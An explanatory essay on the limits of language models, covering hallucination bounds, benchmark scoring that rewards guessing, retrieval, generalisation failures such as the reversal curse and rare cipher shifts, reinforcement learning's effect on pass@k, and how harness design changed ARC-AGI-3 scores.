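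Kalai and colleagues extended this to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They assume that the training data contain no errors and that the correct answers are random. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the data, and w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the frequencies in its training text.

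Suppose a model trains on 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only statement about the person they describe, so s is 0.2. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method achieves an error rate of about 20% with δ at zero, so the bound is close to the best possible.

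In this example, δ is the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/364 and how often those answers occur in the kind of text it trained on. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the text. A model with a small δ is roughly "calibrated", just as a weather forecaster is if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain.

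A model that declines whenever it has not seen a person's birthday replies "I don't know" with near certainty where the text would give a date. This happens about 20% of the time in this example, so δ rises to about 0.2 and the formula no longer requires any errors. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

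Kalai and Vempala write that their bound has "nothing to do with the transformer", and it would apply to any other design that fits its training text equally well. The bound does not explain some well-known errors, such as language models inventing articles and books. Most real publications appear in many places, including catalogues, reference lists and authors' websites, and Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear repeatedly. They suggest that other architectures or training methods might reduce these errors.

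A network's design can add errors of its own. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

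A modern example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, probably in part because the network receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out, which gives the network the letters one at a time.

### Limited storage

Mohsin and colleagues expect five failures to persist as models grow: hallucination, poor use of long texts, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval, and mismatches between text and images. They trace all five to finite storage, too few training examples, and undecidable problems such as the halting problem.

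The storage argument relies on counting. There are 2ᵏ possible sets of answers to k unrelated yes-or-no questions, and at most 2ᶜ different models can be described in c bits. When k is larger than c, there are more sets of answers than models, so for some sets every model of that size gets at least one answer wrong.

This applies to anything with a finite memory, including a library or a brain. For many kinds of fact, the limit is also far from being reached. At 16 bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would come to about 26 trillion bits. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people would take 68 billion bits, or less than 0.3% of the total. However, training uses weights much less efficiently than this calculation assumes, and the model also has to store much more than birthdays, including who these people are.

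In tests by the company Artificial Analysis (2026), larger models generally answer more factual questions correctly than smaller ones, at least among models whose weights are public.

In their argument about training examples, Mohsin and colleagues are right that a model cannot know an arbitrary fact it has never seen, but they overstate how many examples it needs. In their formula, the number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error rate, so halving ε quadruples the number of examples. But if the data contain no mistakes, a model that has seen each fact once and remembers it makes no errors. For a million equally common facts, about 18 million random examples would include every fact with 99% probability. The difficulty is that facts are not equally common, and many appear rarely or never.

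### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers could therefore avoid most of these errors by training models to decline when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because developers train them to score well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing.

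Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is one point for a target of 50%, three points for 75% and nine for 90%. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to adopt this rule, because they doubt that a few specialised tests for hallucination would outweigh the many that reward guessing.

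Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark released in October 2026, already penalises wrong answers. It tests recall of facts in fields such as business, health, law and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer and no penalty for declining to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model but had a net score of 46.

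The published scores imply that Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions, wrong on 22%, and declined or gave a partial answer on 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59%, wrong on about 5%, and declined or gave a partial answer on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the test did not penalize wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. A low rate does not mean that a model knows much. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined almost every question it would have got wrong.

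More knowledge does not automatically make a model more cautious. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the earlier version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score.

Models have nevertheless improved much over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored just above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as correct ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the newer version, which is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

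### Looking facts up

The other main patch is retrieval, in which the harness searches the web or a database and puts the results into the model's context window, so the model doesn't need to have stored the fact during training. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem about trained models does not apply to a system with outside knowledge, though they consider it an open question how well retrieval works at scale. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database made only from the training data can help, because a network may fail to store facts it has seen.

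Retrieval reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generated two follow-up questions for each. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both. Written reasoning also reduced false statements, but models that reasoned for longer gave more detailed answers, which created more opportunities for error.

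When a search finds nothing useful, the model must again choose between guessing and declining to answer, and Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still favours guessing.

A successful search does not guarantee a correct answer either. On the research questions in HalluHard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. The rate at which its sources failed to support its claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so even with search it often cited a real source for something the source did not contain. None of the proofs shows that this kind of error is unavoidable. As Kalai and Vempala observe, there is no clear statistical reason why a model working from a given document must contradict it, because a system that can compare each statement with the document can remove the ones that fail.

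## Dependence on the training data

Gary Marcus argued in the 1990s, long before the transformer, that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training data and fail on inputs that differ from it.

### Copying even numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained small neural networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had one layer of ten units between its inputs and outputs. When training covered all 1,024 possible numbers, the networks learned the task. When it covered only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, they failed on odd ones. They copied the first nine digits and ended with a 0, so 1111111111 became 1111111110. Changing the number of units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. People Marcus asked informally had no trouble copying the odd numbers.

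The cause is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. After each example, it changes the connection from a unit a to an output j by

change = learning rate × error signal at j × activation of a

The last input was 0 throughout training, so the connections leading out of it never changed from their random starting values. The connections into the last output changed only in response to that output's own errors, and its target was always 0. The other nine outputs learned to copy, but this did not train the tenth to do the same. Marcus calls this "training independence".

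The network's answer fits the data, since the last digit was 0 in every example. To learn to copy the digit instead, the network would have had to treat all ten positions alike, and its design did not require this.

Marcus accepts that networks can often handle new combinations of familiar values, but he argues that they fail when a value appears where it never appeared in training, such as a 1 in the last place. More examples of the same kind do not help. By his argument, a network of the day that had learned "a rose is a rose" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Broader training did not help either. After Marcus taught a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers, it still could not reverse odd ones.

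*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003), describes an exception. If its connection weight is 1, a network with one input and one output, each holding a whole number as a single quantity, copies every number, including numbers it has never received. But such a network can do little except multiply by a constant, so it could not learn a telephone directory, for example. Larger networks are flexible enough to learn almost anything, which means they can also learn the wrong rule.

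### The same data with a different network

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the experiment with five-digit numbers, training on the 16 even ones and testing on the 16 odd ones. An ordinary network got 12% of the odd numbers right, averaged over 100 runs. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, got 100%. The data and the training method were identical, so the difference came from the architecture.

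A transformer also uses the same matrices at every position. When a 1 appears in the last position for the first time, it passes through weights already trained on 1s in other positions. Marcus's explanation therefore does not directly apply to transformers. Sharing weights makes the general rule easier to find, but a transformer also receives information about position, so it could still learn that the last digit is always 0.

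Generalization also depends on how a network's input is encoded. In *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), networks with a separate input for each symbol could not extend the idea of "two identical symbols" to new symbols, but networks that represented each symbol as a pattern across shared inputs had partial success. Language model embeddings are of the second kind.

These small experiments show how a network can fail outside its training data, but they cannot show how often a large language model does.

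### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where language models would fail by considering what training on next-word prediction should make easy or hard. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

One of their eleven tasks was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. All 25 shifts require the same method, but writers on the internet mostly use three of them: 1, the simplest; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, a convention on message boards. The researchers gave GPT-4 a hundred encoded news sentences for each shift, along with the size of the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly with a shift of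 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with each of the other uncommon shifts.

The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The table gives some of GPT-4's other results.

| Task | Easier version | GPT-4's accuracy | Harder version | GPT-4's accuracy |
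|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer is a normal sentence | 51% | Answer is a scrambled sentence | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer is a normal sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely sequence | 53% |
| Translating into a secret language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant with a different ending | 13% |

A model that is uncertain about the letters tends to produce plausible text. Given a sentence encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct text was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a subtler mistake by the later model GPT-4o, which decoded "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3 as "ranker zlmqwe". The correct answer was the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe".

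Written reasoning helps. In the same set of examples, GPT-4o correctly decoded "good deeds bring joy" when it wrote out every letter, but misspelled two of the four words when it encoded the phrase without doing so.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the original tests a year later with o1-preview. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though using the second letters took far more tokens. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1-preview sort words that all began with "i". The model was also still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most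 likely.

Better instructions can partly make up for a lack of training examples. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that writes general instructions for a task, and finds that it helps most with the less common letter shifts. The instructions may help by stating what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet.

The newest models solve far harder ciphers. In September 2026, the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Live Science's *A kind of Rosetta Stone* reports that the model found a partial key on the web that explained about a third of the text, and Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) adds that the model helped build a program to work out the rest. The Straits Times' *Mixed feelings* reports that Satoshi Tomokiyo,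 who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September.

The Napoleon letter is strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they have stored, because no published solution existed for the model to recall. But it does not test the weakness that remained in o1-preview. A military letter is likely text, so a preference for likely text helps to decode it, whereas the hardest answers in the tests by McCoy and colleagues were unlikely text. Running a program avoids this problem, since a few lines of code decode every shift and every sentence equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that run Python code.

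### The reversal curse

A fact can be common in the training data in one form and rare in another. In 2023, Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that give B and ask for A. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually could not name Pfeiffer's son. To rule out other causes, the researchers also trained models on invented facts. According to Marcus, the models got none right when asked about these facts in reverse.

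Next-token training explains this well. Training on a sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name adjusts the weights to make her name more likely after his, but this adjustment does nothing to make his name more likely after hers. Marcus saw the result as a repeat of his own from 1998. He had pointed out that a person who hears that Cain's sibling is Abel knows at once that Abel's sibling is Cain, while a well-known network for family relationships could not make this inference for new people.

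However, Evans told Marcus that models succeed when the fact is in the prompt. A model can therefore reverse a relationship between two names in its context window, but it has no way to recall a stored fact in the reverse direction. People have a milder version of this problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. Marcus rejects the comparison, arguing that nobody would accept a calculator that shared human weaknesses. That standard is reasonable for a product, but it does not settle whether the model can reason.

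*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research that followed, reports that the curse affects GPT-type models but not BERT, a 2018 transformer that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. A transformer can therefore avoid the curse. The usual remedy is to add reversed or reordered versions of facts to the training data. One surveyed study argues that scale alone will not be enough, because most facts occur rarely and many never appear in the opposite order. Models can also avoid the problem by searching the web, at least for published facts.

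### Altered school problems

If a model has learned a method, small changes to a question should not make it less accurate. Researchers have tested this by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions, renaming the variables in programs and changing the details of mathematics problems. In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers.

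Scores varied from one version to another, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. Many small models scored several percentage points lower than on the original questions, while GPT-4o scored almost the same. The drop suggests that the small models had partly memorised the original questions.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems of this kind, the weakest model lost about 65 points, GPT-4o lost about 32 and the reasoning model o1-preview lost about 17.

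The results for names and numbers fit the idea of memorised answers, but the kiwi problem points to a habit learned from the training data. Textbook problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on thousands of them is likely to learn to use every number in the question, as schoolchildren sometimes do. The smaller drop in o1-preview's accuracy suggests that further training can weaken this habit.

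### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well for reasons that do not extend to other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

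They trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to find the formula that best fit its answers. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules that worked only for particular groups of orbits. The researchers also gave 2025 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, the orbits and some of the forces and asked for the rest. Those models did not apply the law either.

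This result is less surprising given that training rewarded accurate positions, and Newton's law would have added little accuracy. A planet that circles a single star follows an ellipse, and anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can predict the next position without any notion of force, as Kepler did decades before Newton.

The experiment counts against the hope that good prediction alone produces an understanding of causes. It is less relevant to what a language model can do with physics that people already know. Newton's law appears many times in such a model's training data, and the model can write a program that applies it. A harder test would be to give the model data from a world whose laws are not in any textbook.

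### A survey of reasoning failures

Song and colleagues collect hundreds of studies like these and sort the failures into three groups. Fundamental failures, such as the reversal curse, appear in many kinds of task. Limitations appear in only one field, such as planning a robot's movements. Robustness problems appear when a trivial change to a question changes the answer.

Mistakes in multiplication are good evidence that models use shortcuts. Models often get the first digit of the answer right and the last digit wrong, although the last digit is much easier to work out because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 347 × 586 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. A model that used the multiplication method taught in school would rarely get the last digit wrong, whereas one that estimated the size of the answer would get the first digit right.

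The survey gives less support to the view that the architecture causes these failures. It defines fundamental failures as usually intrinsic to the architecture, but it also attributes them to the training data, next-token prediction and feedback from biased human raters. For example, it traces human-like biases to the training data and the raters, as well as to the rule that each position can draw only on earlier ones. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the causes of several failures remain unclear.

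The survey focuses on failures, so it includes little about successes, and the newest models it names, such as o3-mini, date from early 2025. Some of the failures were already becoming less common by then. GPT-3 mostly failed standard tests of whether it could infer what other people believe. GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of these tests, though small changes to the wording could still make them fail.

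Press coverage made the survey sound more decisive than it was. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* took its headline from Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who was commenting on the survey. It also joined a general statement about reasoning failures to an explanation, "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking", that the survey gives only for the failure to combine several facts or steps. Song told Live Science that scaling alone was unlikely to fix every failure and that new architectures might be necessary, but also that language models were "clearly part of the AGI picture".

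### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning mostly does not give a model methods that were not in its training text. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

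Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To get a steadier figure, researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 53%.

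The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models produce good solutions more often, but that the base models could already produce them.

A trained model can solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many. Suppose, for example, that the base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and that training raises the chance to 90% on six problems in ten and lowers it to zero on the rest.

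| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve some problems at all.

Results at high values of k can mislead, because a model can be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and included programming tasks, where guessing hardly helps. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts.

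Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest. This is direct evidence against the strong version of Yue and colleagues' claim, but the model was small, and small models have more room to improve.

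The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts even an untrained network would eventually write a correct proof, but nobody would say it had the ability to prove theorems. For a user's purposes, turning a one-in-a-million success into a reliable one adds an ability.

Reinforcement learning still requires some successful attempts, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if no attempt earns a reward. The model has to work up to hard problems by training on easier ones that it sometimes solves. Developers therefore need a supply of problems at the right difficulty and a reliable way to score the model's attempts, which is much easier to arrange in mathematics and programming than in law or management.

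### Architecture, objective or data

These failures may come from the architecture, the training task or the training examples, though critics often treat them as evidence against the transformer. McCoy and colleagues point out that all three shape a trained network. An experiment can separate their effects only if it changes one and keeps the others fixed.

Mitchell and Bowers did this for architecture and found that it can determine whether a network learns the general rule. But they compared two very small networks, neither of them a transformer. The comparison between BERT and GPT-type models is more relevant but less controlled, because the two differ in both their training objective and which positions each token can attend to.

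Training on reversed examples succeeds without any change to the network, which suggests that the limitation comes from the data. The result also shows that data and training objective are hard to separate, because training a model to predict the next word of a reversed text is much the same as training it to predict the previous word of the original.

Ciphers would allow a better test. Researchers could train identical transformers from scratch on texts that differ only in how often each shift appears. If a shift of 2 became as easy to decode as a shift of 13 once it was equally common, coverage in the training data would explain the gap. Researchers could then leave five of the 25 shifts out of the training data. If a model could still decode those five, it would have learned the method. If it couldn't, the result would support Marcus, because the model would need examples of every case.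 Repeating the experiment with a different architecture, such as a recurrent network, would show whether the transformer does worse.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses errors on shift ciphers to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. A model that counts along the alphabet should make more mistakes with longer shifts, while one that relies on memory should do well only on common shifts. The paper finds evidence of both memorisation and error-prone reasoning, and finds that the likelihood of the answer also affects performance. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) instead uses randomly generated languages, so that the tasks cannot be in the training data. If models fail on such tasks even when the correct answers are likely text, the novelty of the task is a better explanation than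 the likelihood of the answer.

On present evidence, the training objective and the coverage of the data explain more of these failures than the transformer architecture does. The performance gap between common and rare tasks nearly closed in o1-preview after training for reasoning, and BERT does not show the reversal curse even though it is also a transformer. The architecture probably contributes in the weaker sense that nothing in it favours a general rule over a set of special cases that fit the data equally well.

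This makes the weakness easier to reduce than critics suggest, but hard to remove. Developers can add examples of any rare case they think of, and reinforcement learning can extend a skill wherever answers are easy to check. Marcus replies that nobody can list every case in advance. Chollet's visual puzzles are a more direct test of unforeseen cases, because each one has a rule that the solver has not met before.

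## Unfamiliar puzzles, and how much the harness contributes

Chollet designed his puzzles around his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. By this definition, someone who plays passable chess after one afternoon is more intelligent than a program that beats grandmasters after millions of practice games, even though the program is more skilled. Developers can make a program skilled by giving it more training data or building in their own knowledge, so intelligence in this sense shows only on unfamiliar tasks.

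The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, maintains the puzzles and runs competitions on them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Grids and games

The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 from 2025, use coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Each task has a different rule, which the solver has to work out from two to six before-and-after pairs of grids and then apply to a new grid.

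The table shows an invented example, much smaller than a real one. Each grid appears row by row from the top, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 030, 000, 200 | 000, 000, 230 |
| Second pair | 500, 001, 500 | 000, 500, 501 |
| New grid | 046, 040, 000 | ? |

The rule is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. The first pair would also fit a rule that anything in the top row moves down two rows, but in the second pair the upper 5 moves down only one row because another 5 is in the way. The answer is therefore 000, 040, 046. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no prior training can solve all of its tasks.

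ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. In one game, s5i5, the screen shows coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten or rotate with controls at particular coordinates. The player has to find the controls by trial and error, work out what completes a level, and then plan a series of changes. A language model receives each screen as text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made up a shorthand for this game and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours.

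The score depends on how few actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule used at launch. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Time spent thinking does not affect the score. The value of h comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means people can finish every game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

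### Scores since 2019

For years language models made almost no progress on the grids. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Its training data included the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. This was a concession, because he had argued that language models only match new problems to old ones.

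AI systems nearly solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles less than two years after the benchmark's release. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, at $0.20 per task. In December of that year, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq that has a language model repeatedly revise its answers. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

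When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. By then, people had begun to argue about what these scores measured.

### What the harness keeps between moves

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a controlled test of a patch, because the same model can play the same games in two harnesses.

During a game, a model's only record of earlier moves is the text that the harness gives it. OpenAI's engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

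The engineers changed both settings. Their own harness kept the earlier reasoning and, when the history became too long, replaced old material with a summary, which is called "compaction". On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. (The 7.8% comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses a different set of games.) The engineers did not publish separate scores for the two changes.

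A few months earlier, ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and found three recurring kinds of mistake. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented these as failures of reasoning. OpenAI's engineers saw similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of it to settings that made the model lose its earlier conclusions, which can look like bad reasoning.

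In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, and total costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
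|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. This complicates OpenAI's July explanation. If switching reasoning off leaves no private reasoning to preserve, preserving it cannot explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that rise presumably came from a fuller record of the game.

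In the standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain this. With reasoning off, Astra may have worked through the puzzles in its visible notes, which the harness kept. At low effort, some of that work may have moved into private reasoning, which the harness discarded.

The scoring rule may make the gap between the harnesses look larger than it is, because a player that forgets what it has tried will repeat moves, and the formula squares the penalty for extra moves. A model would score 63% if it completed every level but took 26% more actions than the human standard on each, and it could get the same score by playing perfectly on 63% of levels and failing the rest.

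With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median among those who finished each level. Before launch, it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

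Astra was much less cost-efficient. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed, or about $18 for a successful attempt. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the semi-private set can contain at most 110. The run that scored 99.9% therefore cost at least $171 per game, nearly ten times as much as a successful human tester.

### Added memory or a restored ability

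There is a good case for the claim in the title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard harness gives the model everything it needs to solve each game and leaves it to decide what to write down. Someone with a very poor memory and a notebook could solve the games under those conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to as well. An ability that disappears when the surrounding software changes does not seem to belong to the network. The standard harness also treats every company's model alike, whereas an adapter uses features that one company built for its own models.

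The opposing argument is that the standard harness handicaps the model by discarding its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI trains its models in conversations that retain this reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex retain it too. The human testers had no notebook, but they could remember why they had tried something. On this view, the 62.7% result measures how well Astra performs under a handicap that its training did not prepare it for.

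Chollet largely accepted the second argument. In a reply to OpenAI, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but wrote that general-purpose settings any customer can use are fair if the tester reports the settings and the cost (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

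In work with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness made by hand for one known game and scored 97.1% on that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its designers' understanding of the first game, which was useless in the second. OpenAI's adapter contains nothing about any game, so Astra learned whatever it knew about a hidden game's rules by playing.

The second reading is therefore better for judging what a system built on a language model can do, though the first is right that the memory lies outside the weights.

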